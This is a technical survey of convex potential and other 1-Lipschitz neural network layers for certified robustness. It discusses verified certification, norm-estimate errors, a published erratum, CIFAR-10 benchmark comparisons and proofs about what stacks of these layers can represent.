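Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, computed with exact fractions, and tracked the error from rounding. On a laptop, computing the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 network reached 35.95% certified accuracy at radius 0.141, only 0.22 points below the figure from the unverified code, though the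 network was weak, with 57.7% accuracy on clean images.

Underestimated norms are also a problem for convex potential networks, and ties must still be handled correctly. The rescaling trick might work here too. With ReLU, multiplying W and b by the same positive number leaves the layer unchanged, so someone could publish a network with tiny weights that behaves normally when the norm is exact. The estimated norm could then be badly wrong if an implementation adds a constant to the vector lengths, which the pseudocode of Meunier and colleagues does not do. Such an error would probably ruin the network's accuracy as well, because the layer uses the estimate to compute its output. An error of 0.1% per layer would be much harder to notice.

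Tobler and colleagues did not test convex potential networks. Their proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases or skip connections, and it multiplies the norms of the layers. For a convex potential layer, the general residual bound 1 + Lip(F) gives 3, so a useful verified certifier would also need a proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

Even their certifier assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks round every operation. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, much finer than a norm error of 0.1%, but rounding errors add up over large sums and many layers. They matter most for inputs whose margin is barely large enough to certify. Some recent 1-Lipschitz networks are trained in reduced precision to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that this makes the guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

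### Training 1,000 layers

Errors in the norm estimate could also disturb training, which uses only one round of power iteration per step. If every estimate were 0.1% too low, the worst-case growth over 1,000 layers would be about 55-fold.

Meunier and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 convolutional layers, each with 30 channels. They did so without the usual training aids, such as batch normalization (which rescales the signal between layers), dropout or limits on the size of gradients. All the networks trained stably, although the deepest ones needed a few passes through the training data before they began to improve. The stable training suggests that the worst case did not occur, but it doesn't show that the norms were accurate enough for a certificate.

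The extra depth did not improve accuracy. Meunier and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues had found the same with ordinary convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers. Meunier and colleagues measured only accuracy on clean images, so their experiment does not show whether depth improves certified accuracy.

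## How much certified accuracy do these layers reach on CIFAR-10?

The largest convex potential network in the original paper has 78.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. By early 2026, a newer 1-Lipschitz network trained on the same images had reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy. The two networks also differ in loss and architecture, so the gap cannot be attributed to the layers alone.

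### The original experiment

Meunier and colleagues trained networks of four sizes. In each, the image passes through a stack of convolutional CPLs and then a stack of fully connected CPLs, in which W is an ordinary matrix.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Channels | Fully connected layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 20 | 45 | 7 | 2,048 |
| CPL-M | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2,048 |
| CPL-L | 90 | 60 | 15 | 4,096 |
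| CPL-XL | 120 | 70 | 15 | 4,096 |

Training took 200 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 256, on randomly cropped and flipped images. Each accuracy is the mean of three training runs.

For comparison, they also trained networks with the two orthogonal convolutions that their framework recovers, Cayley and Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC). They kept SOC's training settings and used the best published Cayley architecture. A refined version, SOC+, adds a different activation, a normalized last layer and a loss term that rewards larger certified radii. The SOC+ code was not yet public, so they used its published results.

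The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three radii, in percent. The number after SOC is the number of layers.

| Network | Seconds per epoch | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-S | 21.9 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| CPL-M | 40.0 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| CPL-L | 93.4 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 32.9 |
| CPL-XL | 163 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
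| Cayley | 30.8 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-10 | 33.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| SOC-20 | 52.2 | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC+-10 | – | 76.2 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| SOC+-20 | – | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

CPL-XL beat the Cayley and plain SOC networks in every column. SOC+ with 20 layers beat CPL-XL by 0.7 and 3 points at the two larger radii.

Larger networks helped only a little. Going from CPL-S to CPL-XL made each epoch 7.4 times as long and added 2.9 points of clean accuracy, but only 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. Araujo and colleagues list 236 million parameters for CPL-XL, compared with 21 million for the competing Cayley network and 27 million for SOC-20.

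Smaller batches had a similar effect. With batches of 64 instead of 256, CPL-S gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.2 points of certified accuracy at 108/255, and each epoch took about twice as long.

Differences of half a percentage point in certified accuracy may not mean much. An appendix table gives CPL-XL 32.4% at 108/255, compared with 33.0% in the main results, with the same batch size. The table's caption mentions a normalized last layer, which the main CIFAR-10 results do not use, so the normalization or random variation between runs may explain the gap.

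The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, SOC-20 had higher clean accuracy than CPL-XL and higher certified accuracy at every radius. At a radius of 36/255, SOC-20 had 34.4% certified accuracy and CPL-XL had 33.4%.

### The margin in the loss

Meunier and colleagues trained with a margin loss and set the margin to 0.7. The usual margin loss, the hinge loss, penalizes the network only when the correct logit leads any other by less than the margin. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a lead of 0.7 certifies a radius of 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495, or about 126/255, so the training target was slightly beyond the largest radius in the table.

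Training CPL-S with a larger margin lowered clean accuracy but kept certified accuracy higher at large radii, and a smaller margin did the opposite. Accuracy under attack followed the same pattern.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a network that certifies a large radius around one image may be unable to certify a nearby image of another class. A network's accuracy at one radius is therefore weak evidence about its layers unless the networks it is compared with were trained for a similar radius.

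### SLL and its erratum

Araujo and colleagues reused the four architectures but replaced every CPL with an SLL, which gives each neuron its own step size. They also trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200, used a different loss, and copied the CPL figures from the original paper. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of the layer, the training length and the loss.

Their original figures were also wrong. Computing neuron i's step size in an SLL layer involves dividing by the trainable number qᵢ, and the code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. This multiplied Tᵢ by qᵢ/(qᵢ + 10⁻⁶), so every step was slightly too long and the layer was no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz.

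The error is tiny when qᵢ is near 1 but large when qᵢ is very small. If training shrinks qᵢ to 10⁻⁶, the step doubles. A layer with a single ReLU neuron would then multiply distances by 3 along the neuron's weight vector wherever the neuron is active.

Kai Hu and colleagues found the problem while working on their own networks. Araujo and colleagues added an erratum to their paper in October 2023 and corrected the results in two ways. One trains with the old code and evaluates the networks with the correct formula. The other replaces each qᵢ with its exponential, which is always positive and needs no added constant. The two corrections agreed to within about one point. The table uses the second for the largest SLL network. The AOL network, listed for comparison, has 136 million parameters.

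| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| SLL X-Large, as first published | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |

The correction lowered the largest network's certified accuracy by 1 point at radius 36/255 and by 6.7 points at radius 1. For the smallest SLL network, no figure changed by more than 1 point. Excess stretching that compounds over more layers would explain this pattern.

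Araujo and colleagues reported that SLL beat all earlier 1-Lipschitz networks at every radius. After the correction, AOL is ahead on CIFAR-10 at every radius in the table except 36/255. The paper's main tables still show the old figures, and the corrected ones are in Appendix D.

### How much of SLL's gain comes from the layer?

The corrected SLL network has 14.1 points more certified accuracy than CPL-XL at a radius of 108/255 but only 0.4 points more at 36/255, and its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower. One would expect this pattern from training for a larger radius.

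Araujo and colleagues used a loss from Prach and Lampert's work on AOL. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's logit, divides all logits by a temperature t, and applies the standard cross-entropy loss, multiplied by t. If there is only one rival class, the loss is

t · ln(1 + e^((m − lead)/t)),

where the lead is the correct logit minus the rival's. They set t = 0.25 and m = 1.5√2 ≈ 2.12. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a lead of 2.12 certifies a radius of 1.5, which is about three times the radius that a margin of 0.7 certifies.

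When an image's correct logit leads by 0.7, the hinge loss with margin 0.7 is zero, and a larger lead would not reduce it further. The loss above is 1.42 for the same image, and raising the lead by 0.1 lowers it by almost 0.1, so training still favors a larger lead, even if this lowers accuracy on other images. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature also raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

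Two other results suggest that the loss matters a great deal. First, the AOL network was trained with the same kind of loss, and its accuracies fall off with the radius in nearly the same way as SLL's, although its layers are linear maps followed by a separate activation. Second, Araujo and colleagues kept the SLL layer and varied only the offset. For their smallest network, doubling m from √2 to 2√2 lowered clean accuracy from 73.3% to 70.0% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 15.3% to 22.7%. (These figures predate the erratum, but the correction changed the smallest network's results very little.)

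Araujo and colleagues did not test the effect of the longer training separately. At the listed speeds, 1,000 epochs of SLL X-Large take about 29 hours and 200 epochs of CPL-XL take about 9 hours. They also did not report training CPL with SLL's loss for 1,000 epochs, which would isolate the effect of the layer.

I think the loss accounts for most of the difference at large radii, but these results do not rule out a real advantage for SLL's separate step sizes.

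### The gap between attacks and certificates

Convex potential networks do much better under attack than their certified accuracy implies. Meunier and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD. At radius 0.8, CPL-S was more than 10 points more accurate than SOC-10, but their certified accuracies differ by only 2.7 points at 108/255, the largest radius for which the paper reports certified accuracy.

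The true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network may be well below 1, while Cayley and SOC layers preserve distances exactly. The certificate assumes a constant of 1, so if the true constant is L′, the margin guarantees a radius 1/L′ times as large as the certified one. With L′ = 0.8, for example, an image with a certified radius of 0.4 would be safe up to 0.5.

If this is right, multiplying the logits of such a network by 1/L′ would keep it 1-Lipschitz and enlarge every certified radius. Doing this safely requires a proof that L′ is below 1, which is hard to find for deep networks.

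Meunier and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility and did not measure the constants. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives some evidence against it, stating that experiments show CPL, SLL and AOL layers becoming nearly orthogonal by the end of training. If the columns of W in a convex potential layer are orthonormal, the Jacobian I − 2WDWᵀ is a reflection whichever ReLU neurons are active, so the layer shrinks distances only between points that activate different neurons. A stack of such layers could still have a constant close to 1.

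Other parts of the network could also reduce the distance between inputs. Average pooling shrinks most differences between images, and truncating the last layer's output to ten logits discards any change in the other features. Measuring how fast the margin falls near the test images would help to distinguish these explanations.

The attack may also be too weak, so a stronger one could lower the accuracy. Araujo and colleagues tested their SLL networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The largest network kept 60.2% accuracy at radius 108/255 and 39.4% at radius 1, while its corrected certified accuracies are 47.1% and 20.6%. The attacked networks apparently predate the correction, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the difference of 13 to 19 points suggests that certified accuracy can remain well below accuracy under a stronger attack.

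### Comparisons that hold more of the training fixed

A fairer way to rank layers is to give each one the same training budget. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert, CVPR 2024) compares the layers' memory use, speed and certified accuracy. In another paper, Brau and colleagues report that this study found a benefit from the residual term in CPL and SLL. They decline to rank the layers by performance, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the target radius.

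In the original CPL experiment, CPL-M and SOC-20 train at roughly similar speeds, taking 40.0 and 52.2 seconds per epoch. CPL-M's clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower than SOC-20's, but its certified accuracy is 0.6, 1.5 and 2.2 points higher at the three radii. CPL-S is faster than the Cayley network and slightly more accurate in every column, though by only 0.1 points at 108/255.

CPLs are faster partly because each layer needs only two convolutions, while SOC needs 6 to 12 to approximate its matrix exponential and Cayley layers need matrix inverses. SOC has to recompute this approximation for every input, even after training.

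CPL would probably compare less favorably under a memory limit. The smallest SLL network, which matches CPL-S in depth and width, has 41 million parameters, about twice as many as the Cayley network.

Kuang and colleagues also included CPL among the six methods in their MNIST classification experiment, which limited the networks' Lipschitz constants. The CPL network had two residual layers of width 100, between two projections that change the dimension. They trained all the networks for 200 epochs with the same optimizer.

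CPL had the lowest training loss of all six methods at the three tightest limits, from 10 to 16.7. At a limit of 10, its loss was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Sandwich, another layer with a built-in activation, and 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Kuang and colleagues' own method, which uses sines and cosines as activations. CPL fell behind at looser limits, and at a limit of 100 its loss was about 35 times that of Kuang and colleagues' method.

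The tight limits are more relevant to certified robustness. A network with Lipschitz constant L is L times a 1-Lipschitz network, so a limit of L acts like a temperature of 1/L in the cross-entropy loss. The SLL experiments used a temperature of 0.25, which corresponds to L = 4, a tighter limit than any Kuang and colleagues tested. But they measured training loss and test accuracy, not certified accuracy, and they used MNIST, which is much easier than CIFAR-10.

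In their autoencoder experiment, CPL only matched the best linear method, and Sandwich and AOL did worse at every compression level. The sine and cosine network had 12% to 24% less error than the linear method, so a nonlinear network can do better under this constraint.

### Newer networks without generated data

The table gives the results of newer networks that Hu and colleagues collected in the LipNeXt paper, all without generated training images.

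| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL-XL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, width 1,024 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a network with linear residual branches, in 2023. Lai, Huang and colleagues presented BRONet at ICML in 2025. The smaller LipNeXt network has about a quarter of CPL-XL's parameters, but its clean accuracy is 3 points higher and its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 12.9 points higher.

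BRONet's linear layers are closely related to convex potential layers. BRONet multiplies each spatial frequency of the image by a matrix of the form I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reflects the signal across a subspace, and then applies a separate activation. If the columns of V are orthonormal, the matrix is I − 2VVᵀ, the Jacobian of a convex potential layer with W = V and all neurons on.

LipNeXt also uses orthogonal matrices, but its optimizer updates them directly so that they stay orthogonal up to small errors, which it corrects once per epoch. Instead of using convolutions, it shifts some channels one pixel sideways, up or down, which preserves distances exactly.

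The losses have also changed. LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss, whose offsets depend on which wrong class is closest for each image. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images already certified by a wide margin, so that training can focus on the others. The lead over CPL-XL therefore again reflects several changes.

No network is best at every radius. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 49.0%, but the lowest clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt network is better than the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255, but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a large network learns margins on the training images that don't carry over to new images.

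### Results with generated training data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so several groups add images generated by a diffusion model. This raises accuracy so much that the results are not comparable with those above. Lai and colleagues trained networks on such data using seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, and Hu and colleagues list Lai's results beside LipNeXt's.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
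|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| SOC | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| SLL | 83 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,048 | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, width 2,896 | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For the LipNeXt network of width 2,048, the generated images added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 11.6 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255. The extra data also removed most of the disadvantage of larger networks, since the network with 512 million parameters scores higher than the smaller one in every column.

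More training data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These results also suggest that the choice of layer may matter little once the rest of the training is similar. In the earlier papers, SLL X-Large had 47.1% certified accuracy at 108/255 and the Cayley network had 32.1%. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, the Cayley network is one point ahead of SLL, and all seven methods are within 2.3 points of one another in every column.

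CPL is not among the seven. The most similar layer there is SLL, which trails BRONet by 1.2 to 1.6 points. I would guess from SLL's results that a CPL network trained in the same way would score close to SLL, far above the original figures.

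## What can one layer, or a few layers in sequence, represent exactly?

A single convex potential layer cannot rotate its input, although a rotation is 1-Lipschitz. More training data raises the accuracy of every kind of 1-Lipschitz network, but it does not change which functions a layer can represent.

The reason is that the layer is a gradient. It subtracts (2/‖W‖²)∇f(x) from x, and x is itself the gradient of ½‖x‖², so the layer as a whole is the gradient of the scalar function

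½‖x‖² − (2/‖W‖²) f(x).

The Jacobian of a single layer is a matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, by the same argument that fixed the step size. A 90-degree rotation of the plane sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). Its matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is not symmetric, so a single layer cannot represent this rotation exactly.

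A layer can't approximate the rotation closely either. Because the layer is the gradient of a scalar function, the component of its output along the direction of travel integrates to zero over one trip around the unit circle. For the rotation, the integral is 2π, because the output has length 1 and points in the direction of travel. The difference between the two maps therefore integrates to 2π over a path of length 2π, so the layer's error is at least 1 somewhere on the circle. A layer that sends every point to zero has an error of exactly 1 everywhere on the circle, so no layer has a smaller maximum error there.

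Two layers in sequence can have a non-symmetric Jacobian, because a product of symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. If σ is the identity, a layer with one unit weight vector w is the reflection x − 2w(w·x). The reflection for w = (0, 1) sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, −x₂), and the one for w = (−1, 1)/√2 swaps the two coordinates. Applying them in that order gives (−x₂, x₁), a rotation by 90°. In general, two reflections across lines that meet at an angle θ make a rotation by 2θ.

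### One ReLU neuron folds the space

With ReLU and a single neuron, the layer is

x − (2/‖w‖²) w max(w·x + b, 0).

The map leaves the points with w·x + b ≤ 0 where they are and reflects the others across the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, like folding a sheet of paper along a crease. Meunier and colleagues point out that for b = 0 it equals the Householder activation, which Singla, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021 as an activation function for 1-Lipschitz networks.

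A fold keeps the distance between two points on the same side of the crease. If the points lie on opposite sides, at distances p and q from the crease, their squared distance falls by 4pq. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the two points were 1.4 and 0.6 from the line, so their squared distance fell by 3.36, from 5 to 1.64. Away from the crease, the Jacobian is the identity or a reflection, so a fold doesn't shrink small differences between inputs or backpropagated gradients.

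For w = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, the fold returns the larger of two coordinates followed by the smaller one. At (1, 3), the neuron computes (3 − 1)/√2 = √2, and the layer subtracts 2√2·w = (−2, 2), which gives (3, 1). At (3, 1), the neuron computes −√2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the point doesn't change. A convex potential layer with ReLU can therefore compute the MaxMin activation, although MaxMin can't serve as the layer's σ. A single layer with one neuron per pair can do this for all pairs of coordinates, because the weight vectors of different pairs are perpendicular. Setting W = −I and b = 0 gives the absolute value of every coordinate.

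This form also gives the right Lipschitz constant, 1, because the condition WᵀW ⪯ T holds for the fold with T = 1. Pauli and colleagues obtained the looser bound √2 for MaxMin rewritten with ReLU. Since the same kind of proof gives 1 here, the √2 must come from how they split MaxMin into ReLUs rather than from a limit of the method.

Sorting three numbers takes more than one layer. To put (1, 3, 2) in descending order, the map has to send (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂, x₃, x₁), and the matrix of that cyclic shift is not symmetric. Three folds can sort three numbers by comparing the first two coordinates, then the last two, then the first two again. More generally, d layers can sort any d numbers by alternating between the two sets of neighbouring pairs. Murari and colleagues show that d − 1 folds are enough to find the largest number, with each fold comparing the largest value so far with the next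 coordinate.

Other activations don't give folds. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so with the standard step 2/‖W‖² the eigenvalues of the Jacobian stay between ½ and 1. Such a layer never reflects points, and it is invertible, so a stack of them can't map two different inputs to the same output. A tanh neuron reflects points near its hyperplane, where the slope is close to 1, but moves distant points by an almost constant amount, with a gradual transition between.

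Meunier and colleagues compared the three activations on CIFAR-10:

| Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.8 | 63.1 |
| Tanh | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| Sigmoid | 52.4 | 37.4 |

The missing folds could plausibly explain a gap of 20 points or more, but the training settings may also have suited ReLU better. A sigmoid layer could take steps four times as long and still be 1-Lipschitz, which would let it reflect points near its hyperplanes.

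### The maximum of three planes from two folds

Let a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). These are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The function

g(x) = max(a₁·x, a₂·x, a₃·x)

is 1-Lipschitz. Its graph is an upside-down three-sided pyramid, with one face for each vector.

Two folds and a projection compute g exactly:

1. Fold the lower half of the plane onto the upper half, with w = (0, −1). This sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, |x₂|). The vectors a₂ and a₃ are mirror images across the horizontal axis and a₁ lies on it, so g doesn't change. In the upper half a₃·x is never larger than a₂·x, so only a₁ and a₂ still matter.
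2. Fold along the line where a₁·x = a₂·x, with w = (−√3/2, ½). This reflects the points where a₂ gives the larger value onto the side where a₁ does, again without changing g.
3. Return the first coordinate, which is a₁·x.

At (0, −2), the three planes have the values 0, −1.73 and 1.73, so g is √3 ≈ 1.73. The first fold gives (0, 2). In the second fold, the neuron outputs 1, and subtracting 2w gives (√3, 1), whose first coordinate is √3. At (2, 1), the planes have the values 2, −0.13 and −1.87. Neither fold moves the point, so the result is 2.

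No single ReLU layer followed by a projection can compute g, however many neurons it has. Each neuron makes a crease along an entire line, and the change in slope is the same all along that line. The creases of g are three rays that meet at the origin. Each ray, extended through the origin, runs down the middle of the opposite face, where g has no crease.

The construction with folds is this simple because the three vectors are symmetric. For the maximum of any number of planes, Murari and colleagues first compute the value of each plane as a separate coordinate, then use folds to take the largest. For g, the matrix that computes the three values has spectral norm √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so the first step is not 1-Lipschitz, although the finished function is.

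Folds followed by a projection onto a unit vector can only represent functions whose gradient has length exactly 1 almost everywhere, because every fold preserves the length of the gradient. They therefore can't represent max(x₁, 0), which is flat on half of the plane and requires a neuron with half the full step.

### Are some 1-Lipschitz linear maps out of reach?

In an appendix on expressivity, Meunier and colleagues ask what a stack of linear layers can represent. A gradient step on a convex quadratic function, with step size at most 2/L, multiplies its input by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and any such matrix can arise this way. They state that some matrices of spectral norm at most 1 are not products of any number of these symmetric matrices, and conclude that some 1-Lipschitz linear functions cannot be represented at any depth. The same claim appears in the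 ICML version.

The claim is false. Let A be a d × d matrix with ‖A‖ ≤ 1, and let A = UΣVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. Σ is an allowed factor because it is symmetric with norm at most 1. U is a product of at most d reflections, by the following argument. If the first column of U is not already the first coordinate vector, some reflection sends it there. Multiplying U on the left by this reflection gives an orthogonal matrix that fixes the first coordinate vector and acts only on the other d − 1 coordinates. Repeating this on the remaining coordinates reduces U to the identity in at most d steps. The same argument applies to Vᵀ. Every reflection is symmetric with norm 1 and is therefore an allowed factor, so A is a product of at most 2d + 1 allowed factors.

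Three symmetric factors are enough. We can write A = (UVᵀ)(VΣVᵀ), where VΣVᵀ is symmetric with norm at most 1. The matrix UVᵀ is orthogonal, so in a suitable basis it rotates separate planes and keeps or flips the remaining directions. Each plane rotation is a product of two reflections, and reflections in different planes don't affect each other. One symmetric matrix can therefore apply the first reflection in every plane, and another can apply the second.

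For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0.5, 0) halves the first coordinate, then rotates the plane by 90 degrees. It isn't symmetric, but it is the product of the coordinate swap and diag(0.5, −1), so two layers can compute it.

Instead of a proof, the appendix has a footnote citing a question on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Judging by its title, the question is about a different problem, whether the factorization of a real matrix into two Hermitian matrices (the complex counterpart of symmetric ones) is stable. Wathen (2025), in *On complex eigenvalues of a real nonsymmetric matrix*, notes that every real square matrix is a product of two real symmetric matrices, which has been known for more than a century. The theorem doesn't limit the norms of the factors, and Cleve Moler doubts, in MathWorks' *Symmetric Pair Decomposition*, that anyone knows how to compute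 the factors reliably. Even if some matrix of norm 1 were not a product of two symmetric matrices with norm at most 1, it would still be a product of three.

The claim does hold for shorter steps. If no layer takes more than half of the full step, the eigenvalues of every factor lie between 0 and 1. A rotation has determinant 1, so any product close to a rotation has a determinant close to 1. No factor has a determinant above 1, so the eigenvalues of all the factors must be close enough to 1 that the product is close to the identity, and a stack of half steps can't approximate a 90-degree rotation at any depth. The same is true if the limit is any other fixed fraction of the full step below 1, which sharpens the earlier result that stacks of averaged layers can't compute a rotation exactly.

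### Linear maps with ReLU

In practice the layers use ReLU, so they are generally linear only within regions where no neuron switches on or off. But Murari and colleagues prove that one ReLU layer can compute x ↦ Mx on the whole space if M is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. They pair neurons with opposite weight vectors, as in the earlier example with weights 1 and −1.

This range can't be extended to negative eigenvalues. Far from the origin, a neuron that is on at x is off at −x, and vice versa. The Jacobians at x and −x therefore add up to 2I − (2/‖W‖²)WWᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues. If the layer is linear, the two Jacobians are equal, so neither has a negative eigenvalue. No stack of ReLU layers can therefore rotate the whole plane. A rotation preserves every distance, and no layer can increase one, so the first layer would have to preserve every distance too. Its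 eigenvalues could then only be 1 or −1, and since −1 is ruled out, the layer is the identity. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

The problem disappears on a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A large enough bias keeps a neuron on for every input in the set, so it acts as a plain reflection. The bias also shifts the output by a constant, because the mirror no longer passes through the origin.

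Two more neurons can undo the shift, because reflecting across two parallel mirrors in turn translates the input by twice the distance between them. For example, on the real line with inputs between −1 and 1, a neuron with weight 1 and bias 3 maps x to x − 2(x + 3) = −x − 6. A second neuron with weight −1 and bias −2.5 maps y to −y − 5, so together they map x to x + 1. Both neurons are active for all these inputs.

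Four layers with one neuron each therefore rotate the unit disc by 90 degrees exactly. The table follows two points through them.

| Layer | w | b | Image of (1, 0) | Image of (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | (1, −4) | (0, −3) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 6 | (2, −5) | (3, −6) |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | 24 | (3.4, −9.2) | (3.6, −7.8) |
| 4 | (1, −3) | −14 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first two layers produce the rotation together with a shift of (2, −6), and the last two remove the shift.

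A factor that shrinks some directions needs a step below 2/‖W‖², where W contains only the active neurons' weights. Adding a neuron that never fires, as we did earlier to make up for separate step sizes, reduces the step by raising the layer's ‖W‖². For example, to halve x₁ on the unit disc, up to a shift, take one neuron with weight vector (½, 0) and bias 1, and another with weight vector (√3/2, 0) and bias −1. The second neuron is always off, but it raises ‖W‖² from ¼ to 1, which lowers the step from 8 to 2. The layer then maps x₁ to x₁ − (x₁/2 + 1) = x₁/2 − 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged.

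Five or fewer ReLU layers can compute any given 1-Lipschitz linear map from d dimensions to d dimensions on a bounded set. Three supply the symmetric factors and two remove the accumulated shift. Large biases reduce accuracy in finite precision, because the layers add and subtract numbers much larger than the signal. Gradient descent may not find such weights.

### Convolutions keep part of the restriction

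The factors in the singular value decomposition are arbitrary matrices, but image networks use convolutions, for which something like the claim in the appendix is true. If the image has one channel, its borders wrap around, and all neurons are on, then the Jacobian of a convolutional layer is a symmetric convolution. These convolutions commute, and a product of commuting symmetric matrices is symmetric, so the Jacobian of a stack of layers is symmetric too. Shifting the image by one pixel is a convolution that preserves all distances, but it isn't symmetric, so no such stack can compute it.

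More channels help represent a shift only if they don't all have to shift in the same direction. At each spatial frequency, the Fourier transform turns a layer's Jacobian into a Hermitian matrix. Hermitian matrices have real determinants, so their products do too. *Products of hermitian matrices and symmetries* (Radjavi, 1969) studies such products. Shifting all c channels by one pixel multiplies each channel's signal at horizontal frequency ω by e^(−iω), so the determinant is e^(−icω). For 45 channels and 32 pixels per row, this isn't real at the lowest nonzero frequency, so no sequence of these layers can represent the shift exactly.

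If one channel moves left and another moves right, the two factors cancel and the determinant is 1. Two layers are then enough. The first swaps the two channels, and the second swaps each pixel of channel 1 with the right-hand neighbour of the corresponding pixel in channel 2. Together they move channel 1 one pixel left and channel 2 one pixel right. A 3 × 3 kernel is large enough for either swap. The channels of zeros that Meunier and colleagues append to the image can serve as the channels that move the opposite way.

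If the lack of rotations and shifts were a serious handicap in practice, adding orthogonal layers should help. Meunier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by placing a convex potential layer after every orthogonal layer of two existing networks, and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| Cayley with CPL | 74.9 | 61.7 |
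| SOC-20 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| SOC-20 with CPL | 71.1 | 53.0 |

Both mixtures did worse than CPL-S, which has 75.6% clean and 62.3% certified accuracy. Meunier and colleagues found the mixed networks hard to train, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well such a network could do with the best weights. But it provides no evidence that the symmetry of the individual layers limits the accuracy of convex potential networks.

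## Can a stack of these layers approximate every 1-Lipschitz function?

Meunier and colleagues wrote that their models "may not express all 1-Lipschitz functions". The answer so far is yes for functions with a single output, if the network can begin with an unrestricted affine map into a larger space. The question is still open for the networks people train in practice, which restrict that first map.

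A family of functions is dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions if it can approximate all of them. For every 1-Lipschitz f on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and every tolerance ε > 0, the family must contain a function within ε of f at every point of the set.

### Plain ReLU networks lose slope

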